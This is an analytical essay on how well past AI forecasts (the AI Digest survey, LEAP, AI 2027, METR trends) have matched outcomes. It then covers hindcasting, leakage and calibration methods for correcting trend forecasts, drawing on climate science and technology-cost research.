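Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts reflect the views of an enthusiastic and worried minority, which AI researchers as a whole may not share.

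| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
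| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 |

Five outcomes were higher than the median forecast and two were lower. If the medians were calibrated and the outcomes were independent, at least five of the seven outcomes would be higher than the median about 23% of the time, so the survey is poor evidence of a general bias in either direction.

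The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's reported score raised the record from 2% to 24%. *AI Digest*'s mid-2025 check, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, notes that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who responded before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, the earlier respondents' median was about 30 points too low and the later respondents' about 10 points too high. Pooling the two groups put the overall median almost exactly on the outcome. The measurements also differ, since OpenAI reported the 24% itself, while Epoch AI, which supplied the final figure, measured o3 at 18.7%.

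Respondents forecast higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Some argued that companies tune their models for this benchmark, and others that scores usually saturate quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that the forecasts were too high. It doubts that faulty problems held scores down, because estimated error rates were 5% to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in at least 16% of the problems, so faulty problems may have held scores down more than Epoch AI thinks.

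Forecasters' written explanations suggest they made two mistakes on Cybench. Some judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. This second group was forecasting what companies would disclose, which is reasonable when published results settle the question, but their error is therefore a poor measure of how well they understood the technology.

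The largest error in dollars was on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8, so most respondents would still have been well short.

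By contrast, respondents overestimated the rise in public concern. They expected an increase of more than 1.5 percentage points, but the actual increase was about 0.25 points. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who expected job losses and safety fears to attract attention in 2025.

The survey also had four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with dangerous weapons. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no outcome because OpenAI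 removed that category in April 2025.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals for the seven quantities in the table. The share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 57.7% for revenue to 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged about 77% over the seven questions. This average is weak evidence of good calibration because the 906 intervals were tested against only seven outcomes, and the share for each question depends mostly on where a single outcome fell among the respondents' ranges. Fewer than two in five respondents gave a usable interval, and these were probably the people who had thought hardest about their uncertainty.

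### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) has a better sample, with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. It also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its questions haven't come due, so it doesn't yet provide much of a track record.

Some forecasts that can soon be checked are about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median forecasts for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, about double the 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. On 8 May, METR added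 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Almost eight months of the year remained, so the final figure will very probably exceed all three medians.

That would still be only one outcome, and a calibrated median should be too low half the time. To judge how serious the error was, we would need to know the probability the panel gave to horizons of, say, 6 or 12 hours. Some panellists may have answered after METR published the new value, so the medians probably combine forecasts made with different information, as AI Digest's did after o3.

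### Conflicting scores on LiveCodeBench Pro

LEAP's apparent failure on a coding benchmark needs more careful interpretation. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems that its maintainers continually update and sort by difficulty. In late 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025.

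Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, gives a higher figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't name the difficulty level or the problem set in the text. The figure may come from *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, where the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. It could also be a later result on the 15-problem hard set, where solving eight problems would give 53%.

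The choice of problem set could matter as much as the difficulty level. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench Pro 25Q1*, an unofficial list with unlabelled columns, seems to show a best score of about 6% on the hard problems from the first quarter of 2025. If that reading is right, similar models could score 6% on one set and 33% on another, and both scores could be correct.

The Forecasting Research Institute says LEAP's question will settle at 33% or higher, so 33% is the best-supported figure. Either way, the median expert's forecast for 2026 was too low, and the level forecast for 2030 was reached about five years early.

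The size of the error is much less certain. The model solved five of 15 problems (33%). If those were a random sample of hard problems, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 15% to 58%. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that some model could already solve. A question about the best score on any quarterly set is also more likely to resolve high, because the best score comes from the luckiest combination of model and problems.

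### Surveys of AI researchers and the Navier–Stokes claim

Some of the oldest checkable forecasts come from the surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. In an early round, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed these predictions six years later and found it hard to reach any overall verdict other than "just right". Early and late errors can cancel out in an overall verdict, and some milestones, such as folding laundry, were still pending. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that experts always underestimate AI progress.

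The researchers surveyed in December 2024 may have been much further off. Todd reports that more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one of these, the problem of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids always stay smooth. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and Todd says that doing so could take several years.

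Until mathematicians have checked the proof, the outcome is unsettled, and no forecast should get credit or blame for it. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. If the proof is valid and counts from the date of the claim, his Brier score is 0.86. If it fails and no other AI solves the problem by the deadline, his score is 0.005. If mathematicians accept the proof only in 2029, the score depends on whether the question's deadline applies to the solution or to its acceptance.

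LEAP's version of the question is broader. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. Murphy and colleagues report that the panel's forecast was 60% by 2040. This isn't necessarily more optimistic than the researchers' forecast of 2054, because LEAP's question could resolve as "yes" if a mathematician used AI for an important step, even if no AI had solved a problem alone.

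### What company leaders said

Heads of AI companies have been more optimistic than LEAP's experts, and Todd thinks they were "only a little" too optimistic. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. But the upper end of that range is three times the forecast, which is not a small error. If a ten-year forecast were off by the same factor, the event would come 20 years late.

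The rule is also hard to check, because the leaders' statements seldom include a probability or a definite test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted "ten-person, billion-dollar companies pretty soon", which sets a threshold but no deadline. LEAP made the idea testable by asking when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would report valuations of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave even odds of this by the end of 2032. But this test is much stricter than Altman's, so its outcome won't show whether he was right.

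Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting in July 2025 the progress AI would make in mathematics. Without a count of Schmidt's other predictions, one success is weak evidence that he forecasts well.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

The scenario *AI 2027* contains enough dated figures for its creators to check it against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates how fast each quantity moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so a simple calculation gives a pace of one-third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario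 had the top score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%.

The overall figure was about 65%, but it depends on the averaging method because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the group considers less informative than capability. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Todd cites a later update in which the same group put the pace at 70% to 90%.

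The AI Futures Project uses this ratio to rescale the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. (The group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so it gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.) Using the 84% median instead of 65% would move the later date from mid-2029 to mid-2028, although the evidence is the same.

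The ratio of actual to predicted growth is a useful description of progress, but it isn't a proper score. Suppose an index will rise by 4, 10 or 16 points, with equal chances, and a grader penalises forecasters by how far the ratio is from 1. An honest median forecast of 10 gives ratios of 0.4, 1 and 1.6, for an average penalty of 0.4. A forecast of 16 gives ratios of 0.25, 0.625 and 1, for an average of 0.375. Forecasters would therefore score better by exaggerating, because actual growth can fall short of the forecast by at most 100% but can exceed it by any amount.

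Averaging the ratios, as the group did, can also hide errors. Two predictions with paces of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1, or "on pace", although both were badly wrong. The ratio also doesn't measure how confident the forecasters were. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described its creators' most likely path, with dates earlier than their median dates. Since they thought progress was more likely to be slower than this path than faster, they should have expected a pace below 1. Scoring their judgement would require the probabilities they gave to a pace of 0.65 or less.

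The results also depended partly on the graders' choices. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a path from the graders' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error. The graders also rated how much AI speeds up AI research as behind pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025. Their openness about these choices is a reason to trust the comparison, but a different grader could reasonably have reached a different number.

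### Did almost everyone underestimate progress?

In October 2026, Todd argued that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. He cites his own August 2025 forecast of a 32% FrontierMath score by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it had reached 94% by September 2026. He also cites superforecasters' expectation that OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July. Even in *AI 2027*, the largest company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

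He suggests two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated gains in benchmark scores as additions when they were closer to multiplications. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in half a year, adding 2 points every half-year gives 12% after four more, while doubling gives 64%. (Doubling has to stop before 100%, of course, so this method has its own way of failing.)

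The claim is too broad, though. The AI Digest respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and the most detailed fast scenario predicted faster change than occurred on most of its measures. Todd counts about three of his own March 2025 projections as on track and three or four as too slow. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

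The record may look more one-sided now than it will later, because many of Todd's examples are forecasts for the end of 2026, checked in October. If the best score on a benchmark has already passed a forecast, the forecast was too low, but no one can call a forecast of a record score too high until the year is over. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too optimistic, can't yet count as a miss. Early checks like this reveal underestimates first, just as early checks of date forecasts favour people who expected early dates.

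His choice of questions may also have affected the result, because most concern benchmarks and revenue, and forecasters have tended to be too low on benchmarks before. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. Its author found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The author warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis. If the pattern is real, someone could make forecasters look too low or too high by choosing the questions.

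The benchmarks may exaggerate some gains. Epoch AI corrected a large share of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, between the dates of the 40% and 94% scores that Todd compares, so part of that increase may come from the corrections. Annulments could instead hide underestimates. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* attracted 143 forecasters, but the platform annulled the part about FrontierMath's hardest tier. If forecasters were too low on that benchmark as well, the platform's record won't include the error.

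Since 2022, experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated the probability of high scores on difficult benchmarks, and even people who expected fast progress underestimated revenue in 2025. These misses largely reflect one run of fast progress, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent misses would.

### Which calibration claims the records can support

The XPT record supports the claim that superforecasters' probabilities for high benchmark scores in 2022 were too low. But four related outcomes can't establish a correction factor, and a rule such as "multiply their AI probabilities by four" would turn any forecast above 25% into one above 100%. The record also doesn't show that the specialists had better judgement, because anyone who gave higher probabilities would have scored better on all four outcomes.

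The AI Digest survey gives a rough idea of how large the errors are in forecasts made one year ahead. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 0.7, 7.1, 12.6 and 20 points. Someone who makes a similar forecast with a range of 5 points either way is probably overconfident. Establishing in general that AI forecasters' 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time would take many more years of outcomes, with intervals recorded for all forecasters, not just volunteers.

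None of these records can provide a useful reliability diagram for AI. XPT has one clear yes-or-no outcome among its four AI results, and AI Digest has three, all of which settled as "yes". LEAP asks new questions every month, so it should eventually supply many more outcomes, but it will also need enough questions that settle as "no".

The forecasts of general AI from Metaculus, the researchers and LEAP, whose median is 2050, have no calibration record because they concern events that haven't happened. Short-range results don't substitute for one. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. XPT's next group of questions settles in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then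 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

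## Testing a method on past data and correcting its errors

A forecaster with few settled forecasts can get more evidence from hindcasts, which are made by running the same method on past data. Hindcasts also show how far and in which direction the method usually misses, so the forecaster can correct new forecasts.

Researchers can test a method on past data only if they can rerun it, as they can with a climate model or a curve fitted to data. They can't find out in 2026 what a panel of experts would have expected in 2022, because the experts now know what happened. They can judge surveys and tournaments only by the forecasts participants made at the time.

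### Rerunning the current model

The European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service, which ECMWF runs, publishes seasonal forecasts from several centres. ECMWF supplies hindcasts for 1993–2016 and live forecasts from 2017 onwards. ECMWF's *Seasonal forecasts and the Copernicus Climate Change Service (C3S)* explains how centres make the hindcasts. A centre starts its current model from the observed state of the climate on, say, 1 November 1993 and runs it for as long as a live forecast. It does the same for every later year. Because the hindcasts use the current model, their errors are those of the system that people will use next winter.

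The average of these runs is the model's own climate, which usually differs from the real one. ECMWF gives the example of a region where the model is too cold and the error grows as the forecast goes on. Every run in a live forecast is colder than the observed normal but warmer than the model's normal for the same months. The forecast should therefore be read as a warm season, though someone without the hindcasts would read it as a cold one.

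Hindcasts take a lot of computing, so centres limit the number of runs. ECMWF runs its SEAS5 model 51 times for each live forecast but only 25 times for each hindcast. Fewer runs give rougher probabilities, so the hindcasts tend to understate how reliable the live forecasts are. Some centres keep a model for four or five years and make one set of hindcasts for it. The Met Office makes a new set alongside its live forecasts, so it can change the model more often.

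The number of past years also limits what hindcasts can show. Ferranti (2012), in *Calibration and validation of seasonal forecasts*, cites an estimate that measuring the correlation between forecasts and outcomes reasonably precisely takes about 20 years of data in the tropics and about 40 in Europe, where the forecasts are weaker. Hindcasts for 1993 to 2016 cover 24 years, which by that estimate is enough for the tropics but not for Europe. O'Reilly, Macleod and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades*, studied three centres that have issued live forecasts for 20 years, and warn that the small sample still makes it difficult to draw meaningful conclusions.

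### Leaving out the year being tested

To correct the hindcast for 2005, a centre needs the model's average error. If that average includes 2005, the correction already uses some information about the 2005 outcome. Centres therefore calculate the average from the other 23 years and repeat this for each year in turn, a procedure called cross-validation. Sánchez-García, Voces-Aboy and Rodríguez-Camino, in *Verification of C3S Seasonal Forecasting Systems over Europe and the Mediterranean region*, apply it to both the forecasts and the observations. The effect on a simple average is small, because one year in 24 changes it little. Ferranti reports that cross-validation lowers ECMWF's scores slightly.

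Choosing predictors on the same data does much more damage. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict winter rainfall from one of 50 measurements, such as October sea temperatures in 50 places, and none of them is actually related to rainfall. If the 50 are also unrelated to one another, the best one will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with rainfall over 24 years, positive or negative, purely by chance. Meteorologists call this artificial skill.

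Cross-validation doesn't remove artificial skill if the forecaster picked the predictor using all 24 years, because each tested year has already influenced that choice. Refitting the line 24 times, each time without the tested year, still gives an apparent skill of about 0.18 compared with forecasting the average of the other years, although the real skill is slightly below zero. To remove the artificial skill, the forecaster has to repeat both the choice of predictor and the fit each time, without the tested year.

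Even then, the test does not cover some choices. The forecaster may have put those 50 places on the list after years of reading about past winters, and the people who built the climate model also knew how those winters turned out. Only live forecasts avoid this problem, so it is useful that IRI verifies them separately from its hindcasts.

### A rolling test for AI trends

Leaving out one year at a time is a poor test for a quantity that keeps rising. Anyone who knows the values for 2023 and 2025 can fill in 2024 fairly well, but a forecaster in 2023 doesn't have the value for 2025. A test of an AI trend should therefore use only earlier data:

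1. Write down the method, including the curve, the number of past observations, which models count and how to set the range.
2. Pick a past date and collect the data that were public by then, in the version current at the time.
3. Fit the method and forecast at fixed lead times, such as 6, 12 and 24 months.
4. Make the reference forecast from the same data.
5. Score both against the outcomes.
6. Move the date forward, say by three months, and repeat until the data run out.
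7. Report the errors separately for each lead time, with the number of forecast periods that don't overlap.

The second step is easy to get wrong, because publishers revise their figures. Paleka and colleagues mention that the energy company Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer show the original numbers. An investor who tests a trading strategy on the revised figures for 2000 is using information that nobody had that year.

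Moving the cutoff date forward in small steps gives many forecasts but little independent evidence, because the forecast periods overlap. If a measure has five years of data and fitting the first trend takes two of them, only three non-overlapping one-year forecast periods are left.

### The test on METR's figures

METR's original report, in March 2025, found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. Suppose a forecaster took this as 207 days and started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's current suite. The forecast is

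60 × 2^(days since release / doubling time)

GPT-5 came out 164 days later, so the forecast for it is 60 × 2^(164/207), or 104 minutes. The table gives the forecasts for three later models at three doubling times.

| Model and release date | Measured horizon (minutes) | 207-day doubling | 122-day doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 | 104 | 152 | 215 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 | 150 | 283 | 503 |
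| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 719 | 191 | 428 | 888 |
| Average miss, in doublings | | 1.35 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The 207-day trend was too low by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9 doublings. These are not three independent misses, because whatever put GPT-5 ahead of the trend also contributed to the later two. Nor does measurement error in the outcomes easily explain them. METR's confidence intervals start at 117 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 for Opus 4.5, above the forecasts of 104 and 150. (The starting value is uncertain too, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes.)

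The 89-day doubling time did far better, but METR calculated it in January 2026 from models released since 2024, including GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The data behind the estimate therefore included two of the three outcomes it was tested against. Using information from after the forecast date in a hindcast is called leakage.

Only Opus 4.6 came out after METR had published the 89-day figure, so it provides the only fair comparison of the two rates. A forecaster in late January 2026 could have started from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and projected ahead to February, 73 days after Opus 4.5's release. The 89-day doubling time would have given 565 minutes, and the 207-day one 409. The measured value was 719, which is closer to the faster rate's forecast. This is some evidence for the faster rate, but it comes from a single model and a very short lead time.

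A careful forecaster might have considered a faster rate even in early 2025. According to a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, though this was based on only six data points. A forecast using the middle of that range, about 122 days, would have missed by 0.47 doublings on average, about a third as much as the 207-day rate, with no leakage.

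However, anyone who picks the 122-day rate now, because it did well, is doing what the rainfall forecaster did with 50 predictors. A fair hindcast needs a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing between the long-run rate and the recent one or for averaging them. (Telling a real change of trend from six noisy points is a problem of its own.)

METR's revisions also affect the size of the misses. The horizons in the table come from Time Horizon 1.1, which didn't exist in February 2025. On the old suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, GPT-5 had 138 and Opus 4.5 had 289. Starting from 56 minutes, the 207-day trend would have predicted 97 minutes for GPT-5 and 140 for Opus 4.5. It would have missed GPT-5 by only half a doubling and Opus 4.5 by one. About half of the apparent error for GPT-5 therefore comes from the change of suite.

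METR's March 2026 correction adds another inconsistency, because the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate it and the 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 does not. If the correction lowered the two earlier values by the full 20%, they would be 171 and 256 minutes, and the 207-day forecasts would still be 0.7 and 0.8 doublings too low. It is therefore fairly certain that the forecasts were too low, but not by how much.

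### When language models "forecast" the past

Leakage is harder to prevent when the method is a language model, because its training data may include the outcome. Researchers often test such models on past questions anyway, since live tests take months or years. Paleka and colleagues found several ways that answers leak into these tests.

Testing a method only on questions that have already settled can reveal some of the answers. If a question can settle early in only one way, a forecaster who knows that it settled early also knows the answer. In one data set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had settled by August 2024.

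Questions written from news reports after the event have a related flaw, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. One data set includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The questions in that data set contain enough clues to their answers that even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no ones right.

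Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited to older pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about how the US Electoral College works, a connection that only makes sense after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. One result for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo was dated January 2024 but mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October. A filter can remove pages that mention later events, but the Electoral College pages really are old, and the leak comes from the search engine ranking them using what people found important later.

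A model's stated cutoff date, after which it supposedly has no training data, is not reliable. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They can't confirm that the model learned this from data after its stated cutoff, since the press had already discussed a visit by October and the model might have guessed the date. They recommend allowing a few months after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, testing only on events after the model's release. The same precaution applies when asking a current model what it would have predicted for a benchmark in 2024.

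### A backtest of six ways to predict benchmark scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a rolling test of forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Some methods predict the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. Others first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert that measure to a score with an S-shaped curve.

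They tried two general measures. One is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. To limit leakage when they tested how well PC-1 predicts a benchmark, they left that benchmark out of PC-1 and calculated the weights only from data available at the time.

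The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points for the best models of their time:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The error of 8.2 is probably slightly too low, because it is the lowest of six results and each group contained few of the best models. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, mainly because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. This choice depended less on the test results, so artificial skill should affect that method's error of 9.5 less.

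A more serious limitation is that some of the test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts, published in February 2025, looked about a year ahead. The outcomes reported earlier for the AI Digest survey allow a rough check:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

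Only the SWE-bench forecast missed by less than the typical error in the backtest. The RE-Bench comparison is somewhat unfair, because that forecast relied on runs in which METR made little effort to get the models' best performance. Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecast might be too low. They expected a model to score 1 on RE-Bench, the level of human experts, around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. A model reached that score by the end of 2025, inside the range but close to its early end.

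They also warned that reasoning models, which use more computing power to work through a problem before answering, might improve faster than the older models behind most of their curves. A backtest on the older models couldn't show how large that effect would be.

### How wide the range should be

Those tests mostly concern the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain a continued trend is and checked the answer on decades of technology prices. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

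y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are independent with a standard deviation of K. A forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, multiplies that estimate by the lead time τ and adds it to today's value. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², so the wrong rate contributes τ²K²/m. The τ future shocks contribute K² each, or τK² in total. Past shocks caused the error in the rate, and they are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add up:

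variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 6 past changes and a lead of τ = 3 years, the variance of the forecast error is K² × (3 + 9/6) = 4.5K². A forecaster who assumed the estimated rate was exactly right would get 3K², a third less. When the lead time equals the number of past changes, uncertainty about the rate contributes as much to the variance as all the future shocks. At longer leads it contributes most of the variance, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the lead time rather than to its square root.

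Normally the forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes. Dividing the squared error by the estimated K², rather than the true K², raises its expected value by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). For m = 6 that factor is 5/3, which turns 4.5 into 7.5. The right range also comes from Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal curve when m is small.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. With m = 5, they made forecasts from every possible year for every lead time up to 20 years, 6,391 forecasts in all. The squared errors grew with lead time τ much as the formula τ + τ²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted.

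They attribute the difference to shocks that aren't independent, because an unusually fast year tends to follow another. Their extended formula represents this with a parameter θ, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all lead times. But they chose 0.63 to fit these same errors. Averaging the estimates from the separate technologies gave only 0.25, which their tests rejected. So 0.63 is better read as a correction that worked on this data set than as an established property of technology.

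The selection of technologies is also a mild form of leakage. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether its cost had clearly fallen, which nobody could have known at the start. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster who extrapolated an early fall in the cost of one of those 13 would have made larger errors than the published ones suggest.

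To see how the formulas affect a forecast range, suppose the AI time horizon is now 5 hours and grew by an average of 1.2 doublings per half-year over the last six half-years, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The central forecast for three half-years ahead is 5 × 2^3.6, or about 61 hours.

| What the range allows for | 80% range |
|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 33 to 112 hours |
| Future shocks, with μ and K estimated from six changes | 25 to 144 hours |
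| The same, with θ = 0.63 | 21 to 179 hours |

Even the widest range assumes that the underlying rate stays the same. Farmer and Lafond's data include some technologies whose trends changed, so their measured errors reflect an ordinary amount of such change. In their data, forecasts based on more past changes had smaller errors, up to the 16 tested in the main analysis, as expected if rates were stable. It is not yet clear whether AI measures are equally stable, and METR's figures since 2024 are a reason for caution.

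When two trend methods give the same forecast, their agreement only weakly confirms either one, so it is little reason to narrow the range. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this kind of extrapolation, a version of Moore's law, with Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

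### Four ways to correct a forecast

The simplest way to correct a forecast is to subtract the average error, or bias, found in hindcasts or earlier live forecasts. The average must come from forecasts with the same lead time, because bias can change with lead time. Ferranti shows that ECMWF's model, when started in May, was too cold over the equatorial Pacific in summer, and that this error was larger by autumn. If an AI measure is in hours and grows by doubling, the forecaster should average the errors in doublings instead of hours.

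Subtracting the bias doesn't always help, because the forecaster has to estimate it. Suppose the true bias is b and the errors vary around it with a standard deviation of s. Without a correction, the mean squared error is b² + s². Subtracting the average of k independent past errors removes b² but adds s²/k, so the correction helps only if b is larger than s/√k. With three past outcomes and a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, correcting a bias smaller than about 0.35 doublings increases the mean squared error.

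Another correction rescales the width of the forecast ranges. If a forecaster's ranges imply a typical error of 0.5 doublings but the actual errors have been about 0.8, new ranges should be 1.6 times as wide. Climate centres also rescale the forecasts themselves when a model exaggerates year-to-year swings. In ECMWF's System 4, forecast summer sea temperatures in the central Pacific had 1.30 times the observed variance. Ferranti reports that System 4 was appreciably worse than its predecessor, System 3, before its forecasts were scaled down to the observed variance, and much more skilful afterwards.

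Shrinking moves a forecast part of the way towards the reference forecast:

new forecast = reference + w × (forecast − reference)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and past data show which value would have given the smallest errors. Damped persistence is an example, with the correlation r as the weight. IRI's 40% cap on the probability of "normal" rainfall was a cruder way of keeping forecasts near the long-run average. For an AI measure, the reference needs to include a trend. If a panel forecasts a horizon of 40 hours, continuing the trend gives 20 hours, and w is 0.5, then the new forecast is about 28 hours, half a doubling from each.

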